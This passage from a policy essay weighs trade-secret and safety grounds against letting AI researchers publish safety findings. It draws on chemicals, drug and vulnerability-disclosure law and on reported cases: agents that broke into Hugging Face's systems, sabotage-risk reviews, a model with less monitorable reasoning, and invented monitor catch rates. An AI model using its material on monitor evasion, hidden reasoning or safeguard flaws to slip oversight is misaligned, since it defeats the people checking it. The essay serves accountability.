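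A finding that is merely embarrassing differs from one that reveals a trade secret because it gives readers nothing they could build. If a test shows that a model gives bad advice to people in distress, the company may lose customers because of the defect, but not because somebody copied its work.

Publishing an unfavorable comparison can embarrass a company and help its competitor. Three former Google DeepMind scientists described both this objection and the one about methods to the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 on the company's stricter review of research. They said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic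 and competitive interests. That reply would justify withholding an unflattering test score as readily as a training method.

ITdaily traces the policy change to Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups. Since then, teams working on commercial Gemini products have had more access to resources than research teams. One of the newspaper's anonymous sources called a ban on publishing "a career killer". But much of the work at stake was probably capability research, which a right to disclose only safety findings would not cover. The head of the start-up Iris.ai criticised the new rules to The Next Web, and her example of what the world might lose was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

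Specimen C, the finding that the company's model is less safe than a rival's, is like the comparisons that DeepMind reportedly held back, but about safety. If both models are on sale and the author used a public test, outsiders could run the same comparison, so the company would struggle to claim the result as a trade secret. Its claim would be stronger if the author had used an unreleased model or a private set of test questions. Even then, the author could often report the scores without revealing the questions.

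The company might answer that the result is valuable to a competitor, who could quote it in an advertisement. This argument has some basis, because the federal definition of a trade secret refers to people who can profit from the "disclosure or use" of information. But it would make almost every hidden product defect a trade secret, since rivals gain whenever customers leave over bad news. A drafter could rule out the argument by stating that sales lost because of accurate safety information do not count as commercial harm.

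A better objection to specimen C is that the comparison may be unfair. An employee knows the company's own model well and may have access to its internals, but can test the rival's only from outside. The model that the employee attacked harder will tend to look worse. This is a good reason to make the author describe the difference in access, and perhaps to let the company publish a reply alongside, but a weak reason to let the company suppress a result it could rebut.

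DeepMind's reported refusal to publish other companies' vulnerabilities fits none of the four objections, since the stated worry was about seeming hostile. Google could still argue that its knowledge of a flaw in an OpenAI model is a trade secret. According to the comments on the model law, someone who discovers a secret through long and expensive reverse engineering can have a trade secret in what they find.

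### Competition and safety in the GPT-4 report

Companies also withhold technical details because publishing them might be dangerous, and outsiders cannot easily tell this reason from a commercial one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out GPT-4's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used, how the training data was built and how the model was trained. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing these two considerations against the scientific value of openness.

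The report did not give a reason for each omission. Some of the omitted details could plausibly have helped a careless developer build a powerful model sooner, and nearly all of them would have interested a competitor such as Google. A right to publish has to treat safety and commercial reasons for withholding differently, because publishing a dangerous detail could defeat the purpose of the right, while a purely commercial interest might not justify withholding. A rule could therefore require a company to give its reason for withholding each passage and explain how publishing it would cause harm. US chemicals law requires something similar of companies that claim confidentiality.

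### Chemical safety studies

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, has had to separate safety results from commercial secrets since 1976. It defines a health and safety study as "any study of any effect" that a chemical or mixture has on people's health or the environment, including the information underlying the study. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) quotes and interprets this definition. The federal regulations in the eCFR add that the term should be read broadly and covers more than formal studies.

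Under the act's confidentiality section in the U.S. Code, commercial confidentiality does not prevent the agency from releasing a health and safety study once the chemical is on sale, or once the law requires companies to test it or notify the agency about it. The agency may not use this provision to release information that "discloses processes used in the manufacturing or processing" of a chemical, or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. But the agency must release even confidential information if it decides disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider costs in making that decision.

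US pesticide law has a similar structure. Under the U.S. Code, manufacturing and quality control processes and the identity of deliberately added inert ingredients stay confidential unless the agency first finds that disclosure is needed to protect against an unreasonable risk.

The main dispute in chemicals law has been over whether a chemical's name can be kept secret. A study that reports liver damage from an unnamed substance is little use to the people who work with it. Manufacturers reply that the name may show competitors what makes the product work. When the agency began calling for safety studies to disclose chemical names, an article in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012) urged it to reconsider. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, has complained that officials unlawfully let companies hide the names of chemicals in reports of substantial risk.

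Under amendments to the law that Congress passed in 2016, a company that claims a chemical's identity as confidential must supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as practicable while hiding the secret features. Most claims also expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

In its 2023 rule, the agency listed information that does not belong to a study even when it appears in the same document. J. J. Keller's *Definitions* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the regulation, gives four exclusions:

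- the identity of the submitting company, and of a laboratory closely tied to it
- internal code names for the substance
- personal details of laboratory staff and study participants
- plans for product development, advertising or marketing, and financial data

The chemical's own name is not on the list. Some commenters wanted more exclusions and others wanted none. The agency refused to add any, partly because it could not say that the extra items would never be needed to interpret a study.

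That reasoning would apply well to AI. A finding would include whatever a reader needs to interpret it, but not a product launch date or an internal code name. The first exclusion would not apply well, because "specimen C" is meaningless to a reader if the company can remove its own name.

### How often companies overclaim

The chemicals law also provides decades of evidence on how companies behave when they can label information confidential. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarised a 1992 study that the agency commissioned from the consultancy Hampshire Research Associates. Denison worked for EDF, which wanted tighter limits on secrecy, but the consultants used the agency's internal records for 1979 to 1990.

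They found confidentiality claims in more than 20% of health and safety studies, even though the law largely excluded such studies from protection. In 1990 the agency challenged every claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and in every case the company withdrew or narrowed the claim. The agency had not selected only suspicious claims, so the result is hard to dismiss, although some companies may have given way because defending a claim was not worth the expense.

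The consultants saw in these cases an "apparent reliance on [confidential business information] claims to avoid embarrassment or adverse public reaction". One company had hidden its own name and its chemical's name. It explained that the health effect in the study was "highly unusual", and that it wanted to do more research before causing possibly unnecessary concern. A frontier developer could give the same explanation for holding back specimen A, but even if it were sincere, it would not be a claim about trade secrets.

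Companies claimed confidentiality more often when they didn't have to justify the claim upfront. In the first four years of the programme for new chemicals, when they did have to, about 70% of submissions treated the chemical's identity as confidential. The agency then dropped the requirement, and the share reached 92% by 1990, though other changes over those years may explain part of the increase. By 2009, about 95% of notices on new chemicals contained some confidential information, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO had reported in 2005 that the agency said it lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of claims.

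Trade secret claims were much rarer in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial pollution. In 1988 companies made 23 claims in more than 70,000 forms, or about 0.03%. They had to justify each claim when they made it and have a senior official certify it, and they faced penalties if it was false. The register also allowed claims for only a few kinds of information, which would have reduced the number even if every company had been honest. But the gap between 0.03% and the majority of new-chemical notices is too large for that restriction alone to explain.

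More recent figures are more favorable to industry. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 10,693 cases with a final decision between June 2016 and April 2025. EPA approved every claim under review in 6,483 of them, denied every claim in 3,042 and reached a mixed decision in the remaining 1,168, so companies lost at least part of their claim in about 39% of cases. These figures cover all kinds of information, much of it unrelated to safety studies.

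If frontier developers behaved similarly, a definition that excluded anything a company called a trade secret would leave out many findings because of invalid claims, but a definition that presumed all such claims invalid would be wrong about most of them.

### Pesticides and "emissions" in Europe

Under European Union law, public authorities can generally refuse to release documents if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, but not if the request concerns "information on emissions into the environment". The law treats the public interest in disclosing such information as overriding, so disputes are about what that phrase means.

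Greenpeace's Dutch branch and the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe tested the EU's rule on disclosing emissions information by asking the European Commission for documents on the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission withheld details of the weedkiller's composition, including its impurities, which could reveal how manufacturers made it. In 2013 the EU's General Court sided with the campaigners because it found that the information related directly enough to emissions.

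The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling in November 2016. It rejected the Commission's argument that "emissions" meant only releases from factories and similar installations, so the phrase could cover a pesticide sprayed on a field. But the information had to concern releases that were actual, or foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. It could include what the public needs to check whether the official assessment of those releases was correct. A looser link to emissions was not enough, because nearly all information about a pesticide has some link to its release, and commercial confidentiality would then have protected nothing. The General Court reconsidered the case in 2018 and ruled against the campaigners.

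On the same day in 2016, the Court of Justice ruled in a Dutch case in which a beekeepers' foundation wanted to see studies of the insecticide imidacloprid that Bayer wanted to keep confidential. The court held that studies of a pesticide's effects can count as information on emissions, even if they were done in a laboratory, as long as the test conditions represent realistic use, which excludes tests with doses far above what farmers would apply.

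Campaigners had more success in getting studies of glyphosate's health effects. The European Food Safety Authority had refused to release parts of unpublished studies on glyphosate's toxicity and whether it causes cancer. In March 2019 the General Court annulled the refusals in two cases, one brought by a private citizen and the other by four members of the European Parliament. Farmers had sprayed glyphosate for decades, so its release into the environment was not hypothetical. The court also held that the public was entitled to the studies' methods and experimental conditions, not just their results.

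An AI law could borrow the idea by overriding secrecy for information on a model's effects in actual or foreseeable use. This would cover specimen C and much of specimen F if the products were on the market. It would be harder to apply to safety tests that push a model into extreme situations, because a company could compare them to tests that use an unrealistic dose. Researchers often use such tests because the behaviour they fear is rare in ordinary use. The law also would not easily cover harm from a model that the company has not released, such as an escape from a test environment.

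### Clinical trial reports

Drug regulation deals more directly with product results. Before a medicine goes on sale in the EU, its maker gives the European Medicines Agency long reports on how the clinical trials were designed and what happened to the patients. The agency releases these reports on request and, under a policy adopted in 2014, also publishes many of them on its own initiative. It removes personal data and commercially confidential information, which the policy defines, in substance, as non-public information whose release could undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. The policy generally does not treat clinical data as confidential.

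PTC Therapeutics challenged a release of this kind. Another drug company had asked for the report on a trial of Translarna, PTC's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the agency decided to release it with a few passages removed. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential because a competitor could use it as a guide to getting its own drug approved.

PTC lost in the General Court in 2018 and again in the Court of Justice in January 2020, although an adviser to the higher court had recommended ruling in its favour. The judges held that the agency did not have to presume the whole report confidential. A company that objects to release must explain, passage by passage, how it would harm its commercial interests. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical.

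That burden would suit many disputes over AI papers. A developer that objected to a 40-page report on deception would have to identify the paragraphs a competitor could use and explain how. It could not win by pointing out that the whole report reflected years of expensive work, which PTC could also truthfully say.

However, drug companies have less to lose from this openness than frontier developers do. A patent usually stops competitors from selling a copy of the drug, and for some years a competitor cannot rely on the original maker's data to get a copy approved. Frontier developers have no comparable period of protection. A developer could try to patent a training method before publishing it, but would struggle to prove infringement because competitors train their models in private.

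### Toxicity results and training methods

All these laws govern what an official may release from a company's files. None of them gives the scientist who did the study a right to publish it, and the company can usually object before anything becomes public. A drafter could borrow wording from these laws to create a publication right, but would still need a procedure for hearing the company's objections.

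The wording works best when a reader can use the result without knowing how the company made the product. A chemist can report that a solvent damages the liver at a certain dose without disclosing the reactor temperature. Some AI findings can be separated from production details in the same way, as the table shows.

| Specimen | Comparable to a toxicity result | Comparable to a recipe |
|---|---|---|
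| A. Model helps with a weapon | How much the model helps | The technique for drawing out its best performance |
| B. Training method reduces deception | How far deception falls | The whole method |
| C. Model is less safe than a rival's | Both models' scores | Usually nothing |
| D. Architecture makes reasoning harder to monitor | How much the monitor misses | The architecture |
| E. Product displaces workers | How many jobs disappear | Nothing technical, though the data may identify customers |
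| F. Safeguard has an exploitable flaw | How often the safeguard fails | How the safeguard works |

Specimen C is the most commercially damaging of the six findings, but it also appears to be the easiest to separate from trade secrets. Specimen B can hardly be separated from them at all. If the author may say only that some method makes models less deceptive, the paper would promote the company without giving other developers anything they could act on.

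Specimen D is harder to classify. A generic description, like the generic name of a chemical, might warn other developers without revealing the design. The author could write that models become harder to monitor when they carry information between steps in a form that people cannot read. This might be enough for a competitor to recognise the problem in its own models, but it might also give away the idea. A competitor who knows only a chemical's generic name still has a good deal of laboratory work to do, but in AI a sentence can contain most of the secret, as the instruction to "think step by step" once did.

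The nearest chemical equivalent to specimen D is a toxic impurity introduced by the manufacturing process. The hazard is difficult to describe separately from the process, and impurities were among the details that the campaigners failed to obtain in the first glyphosate case.

US and EU legislators have treated such cases differently. The US chemicals law protects the secrecy of a manufacturing process unless an official finds that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. A 2019 EU food safety law, passed after the controversy over glyphosate, also lets companies keep manufacturing processes confidential, except for information relevant to assessing safety. Under a rule like the American one, specimen D's architecture would stay secret until someone showed that the danger was serious enough, while under a rule like the European one, the company would lose its claim to secrecy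 as soon as the architecture proved relevant to judging whether the model was safe.

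## Papers that mix safety findings with secret or dangerous material

A mixed paper contains a safety finding together with capability, commercial or hazardous material. Even when a law settles what may stay secret, someone still has to produce a readable version of the paper by separating the protected part from the rest, which is called severance. If severance usually works, the definition of a safety finding can be fairly rough, because a mistake only exposes a few passages the company could have kept secret or withholds a few the public should have seen. Otherwise, every dispute is about the whole paper.

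### Five ways to handle a mixed paper

An author who cannot publish everything has five main options, and can combine them.

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redact passages | The author's own wording, with visible gaps | The steps that others need to repeat the work |
| Split the paper in two | A safety paper that reads normally | The link to the other half, and any sign that it exists |
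| State the result without the method | A quick warning | Most of the evidence |
| Delay publication | The whole paper, eventually | The chance to act on it in the meantime |
| Release it to a limited audience | A full check by a few qualified people | Public scrutiny |

The advantage of redaction over splitting is that readers can see the gaps. Someone who finds three blacked-out lines in a training procedure knows what to ask about, but a company that splits a paper can publish the safety findings as if they were the complete paper. A rule could prevent this by requiring a notice that describes what the author left out.

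Splitting a paper works best when the two parts come from different experiments. A team could publish a new monitoring tool and withhold details of the training run that produced the model it was tested on. Specimen B can't be split this way because it has only one method.

Delaying a paper works for secrets that expire, such as a product plan or a flaw that developers can soon repair. A training method can stay valuable for years, so a delay long enough to protect the company might last until the safety finding is no longer useful.

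When a paper is shared only with a limited audience, people who can judge the work see all of it. They usually have to promise secrecy, so the public learns their conclusions but not all of their reasons.

### What OpenAI could remove from an outside investigation

A detailed example of redaction comes from the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and the terms of publication.

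OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information, and the published terms include no limit on its reasons for doing so. When it did, OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to tell readers that something had been removed.

The terms also covered cases in which the two sides could not agree how to describe information that OpenAI had removed. The investigators state at the top of the document whether, in their view, any important information was removed in this way. They reported none, writing that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If there had been any, readers would have learned that something important was missing, but not what it was.

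The text notes several removals, all of which the investigators attribute to intellectual property:

- some figures, in a passage about the length of the agents' records
- most of the agents' reasoning in its original words
- part of the name that one agent had given itself
- some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved

The limit on original wording shows how a report can paraphrase restricted passages instead of omitting them. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Readers still get the sense of each of these passages and can tell which words are the agent's own. But they cannot check a paraphrase against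 the original, which matters when people disagree about what a model intended.

The phrase "important to our conclusions" is also narrower than it seems. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI had set the dates under investigation. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went. Details about the main model's training could matter a great deal to another developer even if they had little bearing on the seven answers.

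OpenAI both redacted and commented on the draft. In response to the comments, the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Critics objected online that a report isn't independent if the company under investigation can edit it in this way, and that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Others complained about the narrow scope, and some suspected that OpenAI was mainly protecting research secrets about its internal model.

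The published terms support the complaint about control. However, OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work and invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. The investigators' report also included information that OpenAI's own report did not. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the two documents, which came out on the same day. OpenAI's 37-page report contained no code, left out the agents' actual messages, and omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The outside report ran to 91 pages and quoted both messages and reasoning. A heavily conditioned right to publish can still be worth having if the public would otherwise have only the company's own summary.

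### Two other arrangements for redaction

METR had used different terms earlier in the year for a study of several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participants had no right to approve the final text, which METR calls an improvement on earlier agreements that required approval for certain evaluation reports. They could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR pointed out only the redactions it thought mattered most. Until a company approved its own non-public information for inclusion, it could also leave the project without anyone announcing it.

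A company's silent withdrawal is worse for readers than a redaction, because a redaction at least shows that the company had something to remove. If the developers with the worst results are the most likely to withdraw, the published results will look too favourable, and outsiders won't be able to estimate by how much.

Anthropic tried a third arrangement in October 2025, when it published a redacted version of its own assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their wishes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of such actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR (2025), which had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts, published a separate review alongside the report.

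METR also received written answers, interviews with key employees and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR tried to show in the text where its conclusions rested on evidence the public could not see. It agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment and considered whether the redactions were justified.

Anthropic and METR repeated the arrangement in 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's argument and what Anthropic removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a related exercise in which METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

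This arrangement lets readers who cannot see a passage learn that an outsider saw it and thought the cut reasonable. In the OpenAI investigation, the company made cuts to a report that outsiders had written. Anthropic wrote and cut its own report in the reviews, and outsiders commented on the cuts. Either approach could be adapted to an employee's paper, but both depend on readers trusting the outsider.

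Reviewers can also describe redactions by category afterwards. When asked about an earlier report, Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had left out, including longer extracts from a model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight. A publication right might well be meant to be closer to formal oversight, so the same terms could be too weak for it.

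### The reporting on OpenAI's Astra

Specimen D, the architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, closely resembles a case from September 2026. That case concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one step of computation, so to solve a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Developers can read them too, and a model's monitorability is how well this lets them catch misbehaviour.

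Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, in part of the model. An ordinary model passes its input through a stack of layers once before writing the next piece of text, while a looped model passes it through some of the same layers several times. This can save computing power, but the extra steps never appear in words.

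Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. If other companies copied the technique and took it further, people might no longer be able to follow a model's reasoning at all. On this view, OpenAI's competitors most needed the safety finding.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in response that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said the company cared deeply about monitoring and would share more about the architecture later. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of looping to keep the models' reasoning legible.

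That single figure was useful to outsiders. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted online before the release, argued that depth matters more than looping itself, because a 32-layer model looped twice is no deeper than a 64-layer model run once. Its author guessed that Astra had three or four loops and found the figure reassuring about the current model.

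Greenblatt had asked three questions that readers could not answer from the figure: whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops after training, whether Astra could do much more reasoning in a single step than earlier models, and whether the design made much deeper models a natural next step. All three concern the architecture, so a paper that left it out would leave them open too. Raschka, who also set out to explain the technique, had to start from what he called "rumors" and from other people's published research.

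OpenAI meanwhile published the safety result, acknowledging in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview reports that Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there, though also less likely to break safety restrictions overall. It does not mention the architecture. The fuller *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, puts the change more strongly, calling it a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

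In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) offered three causes for the decline: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He did not name the architecture as a cause, and he had said earlier that the trend did not depend on changes to the architecture.

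The real case differs from specimen D in that the specimen's author knows the architecture is to blame. With Astra, the company reported a measured effect and journalists reported a design, but no published experiment connected the two. Pachocki may be right about the causes, but readers could not test his explanation against the alternative.

A regulator might be able to ask about causes without the answer reaching a competitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper Pachocki co-wrote, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the paper's request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Because the filing goes to a limited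 audience, it would not warn the competitor either.

### Specimen D in three versions

The author of specimen D could write up the finding at different levels of detail. The figures here are invented.

1. Full detail: The company's new model runs a block of 20 layers eight times before it writes each piece of text. Researchers trained two models that were identical except for the loop. A monitor that reads written reasoning caught 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage by the ordinary model, and 60 of 100 by the looped one. The layer design, training settings and test cases follow.
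2. General cause: Researchers compared two models that differ mainly in how much they compute between written words. With several times as much hidden computation, the monitor's catch fell from 90 in 100 to 60 in 100. The test cases follow.
3. Bare conclusion: The company's next model will be harder to monitor than its current one.

If the paper gave full details, another developer could build a small pair of models and repeat the experiment. A well-equipped university could too, since academics have studied looped transformers since 2023 and have trained one with 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But full details would reveal the company's layer design and settings, which readers would need to repeat the experiment exactly but not to understand the danger.

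An outsider could check some of the general version. The counts are enough to work out whether the drop might be luck. Treating the tests as independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points. A drop of 30 points is five times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. An outsider could also test the general claim on published looped models. What nobody outside could confirm is the company's own figure, or that the two models really were alike in other ways. An evaluator with access to the full version could confirm both and say so publicly, much as METR did for Anthropic's redacted report.

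Nobody outside the company could check the bare conclusion before the model's release. Afterwards, outsiders could study the model's behaviour but perhaps not its reasoning. OpenAI, for example, hides the raw chain of thought from users. The bare conclusion would still give customers and regulators a reason to ask questions. Another developer would learn that something had gone wrong at a competitor, but not what to avoid.

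The general version therefore keeps most of the safety value, but it also reveals some secret information. An engineer who read about extra computation between written words would soon think of looping. That technique is already public, so the remaining secret is that a leading company has made it work in a large model. This is valuable to competitors because the published research summarised in the Astra essay left it unclear whether more loops would help at the scale of a frontier model. In that research, the model with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops, but the largest looped model, from July 2026, used only two. A rule that protected the general version would have to accept that competitors sometimes learn which direction is promising.

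### Flaws that attackers could use

In specimen F, a safeguard has a flaw that others could exploit, so secrecy may protect the public as well as the company. Computer security has a standard procedure for such flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can repair it, and the two agree on a publication date, often 90 days later, to allow time for the repair. The finder can usually publish on that date even if the maker has done nothing, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

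An employee has no such leverage, because the maker is also the employer and a confidentiality agreement still applies after ninety days. A right to publish after a set waiting period could supply the missing deadline, since the company would know it could not delay indefinitely.

The procedure gets harder when several companies share a flaw, because each company told about it could leak it. Researchers who discovered the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws alerted chipmakers in mid-2017, and the public learned of them in January 2018. For specimen F, the author or an official would have to contact every developer that uses a similar safeguard. The employer might reasonably worry about telling competitors first, but it could hardly claim that doing so endangers the public if those competitors have the same flaw.

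Some flaws in AI models also cannot be fixed quickly. Unlike a faulty line of code, which a programmer can often correct, a weakness in a trained model may require retraining and can remain afterward. If the flaw is still unfixed at the deadline, the author would have to choose between informing attackers and leaving customers unaware.

Secrecy gets less useful the longer it lasts, because attackers may find the flaw themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance of finding it each month. The chance that they will have found it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, after three months and 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, after a year. A three-month delay might give defenders a real advantage, but after a year secrecy would probably protect only the company's reputation.

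Separating a paper's safety findings from its dangerous details can help while developers repair a safeguard. The author could immediately publish how often the safeguard fails and which kinds of product rely on it, but send the working attack only to developers. Customers could then add other protections. After the repair, the author could explain the cause of the failure and still omit the exact inputs that defeat the safeguard. Other researchers could not repeat the test as easily, but they could request the inputs from the author.

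### Lists of dangerous research

Biology has relied more on lists. A 2012 US government policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could readily misuse to do serious harm, listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Research that involved at least one item from each list got extra review. Reviewers could recommend safeguards, including changes to how the scientists communicated the work. The government widened the policy in 2024, and a 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace it.

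Research on a listed subject faced a review, not an automatic ban, and scientists could predict fairly easily from the list whether their work would be reviewed. An AI version could list kinds of content instead of subjects, such as working instructions for a weapon, inputs that reliably defeat a safeguard in current use, and details that would help a thief steal a model. It would cover the instructions the model produced in specimen A, but not the finding that the model helps with a weapon. It would also cover specimen F's working attack, but not its failure rate.

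But pathogens are easier to list than AI flaws. A laboratory knows which virus it is working on, and new ones are fairly rare. A new method of attacking AI models may not resemble anything the drafters had seen. A general item such as "information useful to attackers" would bring back the vagueness a list is meant to remove.

Even experts with access to full papers have disagreed about whether to publish them. In late 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets to publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials tried to set up a system for sharing the full papers with scientists and health authorities who needed them, but it was not yet operating in March 2012, when the board reviewed revised versions. The board approved one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6, and both were published that year. Releasing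 a paper to a limited audience requires an institution that can vet readers, which is difficult to build while the paper awaits publication.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar problem after finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

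In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they did not consider an immediate threat to the public, and they announced no pause.

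The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure, but reasons that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause would delay defenders without stopping all potential attackers.

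In her argument, a company that withholds the details of an attack for a time can still let its researchers and outside cryptographers work on the defence, though it could easily treat the two decisions as one. This suggests that, under a publication right, a finding of real danger should limit which details the author may publish and how long that limit lasts, but should not give the company a reason to suppress the whole subject.

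The right also might not cover these findings. They are capability findings, because they show what AI models can do, and they reveal flaws in systems that the companies do not own. But a warning that AI can now find such flaws is plainly about how AI could cause harm. In this case the warning can be separated from the mathematics, and the companies have in effect already published the warning.

### Telling a real hazard from a pretext

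Companies have an incentive to describe commercial objections as safety concerns, because people accept secrecy more readily when it protects the public. Outsiders who cannot read the withheld passage can still look at evidence around it.

The first thing to ask is what the passage would let a reader do that they could not do already. A working attack on a safeguard in current use would clearly give readers a new ability. A statement that a model uses looping would not, since the technique has been in academic papers for years, so a company's reason for keeping it quiet would have to be commercial. This test resembles the clause in California's SB 53 that excludes harm from information people could already get elsewhere.

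If a company believed a finding was dangerous, it would probably have limited internal access to it before the dispute and alerted people who could fix the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI say they took such steps over cryptography. A claim of danger would be less believable if the result had circulated freely among product teams until somebody asked to publish it.

A company's conduct can leave it unclear whether it is restricting access for safety or for secrecy. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to its own researchers, as a company would if it considered the model dangerous. These steps also kept the outside investigators from testing the model, so some critics thought OpenAI wanted to protect research secrets.

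A company that objects to publication because of a real hazard can usually estimate when the hazard will end. If it is worried about an unrepaired flaw, for example, it can agree to publication after the repair or after a certain date. A company protecting a commercial advantage has no natural date to offer, so a missing date is a reason to question the objection. It doesn't settle whether the hazard is real, because some hazards, such as instructions for a biological weapon, last indefinitely.

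Comparisons with what the company publishes voluntarily can expose a double standard. When the results were good, Anthropic described in detail how it trained its models to misbehave less, so it would struggle to argue that similar detail was too dangerous in a paper with bad results. The same comparison counts in OpenAI's favour because it was candid about Astra's monitorability, although it released the measurements and not the design.

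Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding material. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought mainly to keep them free of training pressure that could make them misleading. A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts, citing intellectual property. Each explanation is plausible, but readers can't tell how much each one contributed to a particular cut.

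A rule could avoid the question of motive by keeping the passage out whenever the danger alone would justify withholding it, even if the company also profits from the secrecy. Otherwise, the company would have to make its case under the rules for trade secrets. Deciding whether the danger is sufficient takes someone who has read the passage, understands the attack and does not work for the company.

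## Who decides disputed cases

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The case concerned what they had shared with outsiders, not a publication, but it shows what can happen when only one side judges a dispute over safety information. OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated whether the researchers had broken them and chose the penalty.

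### The dismissals at OpenAI

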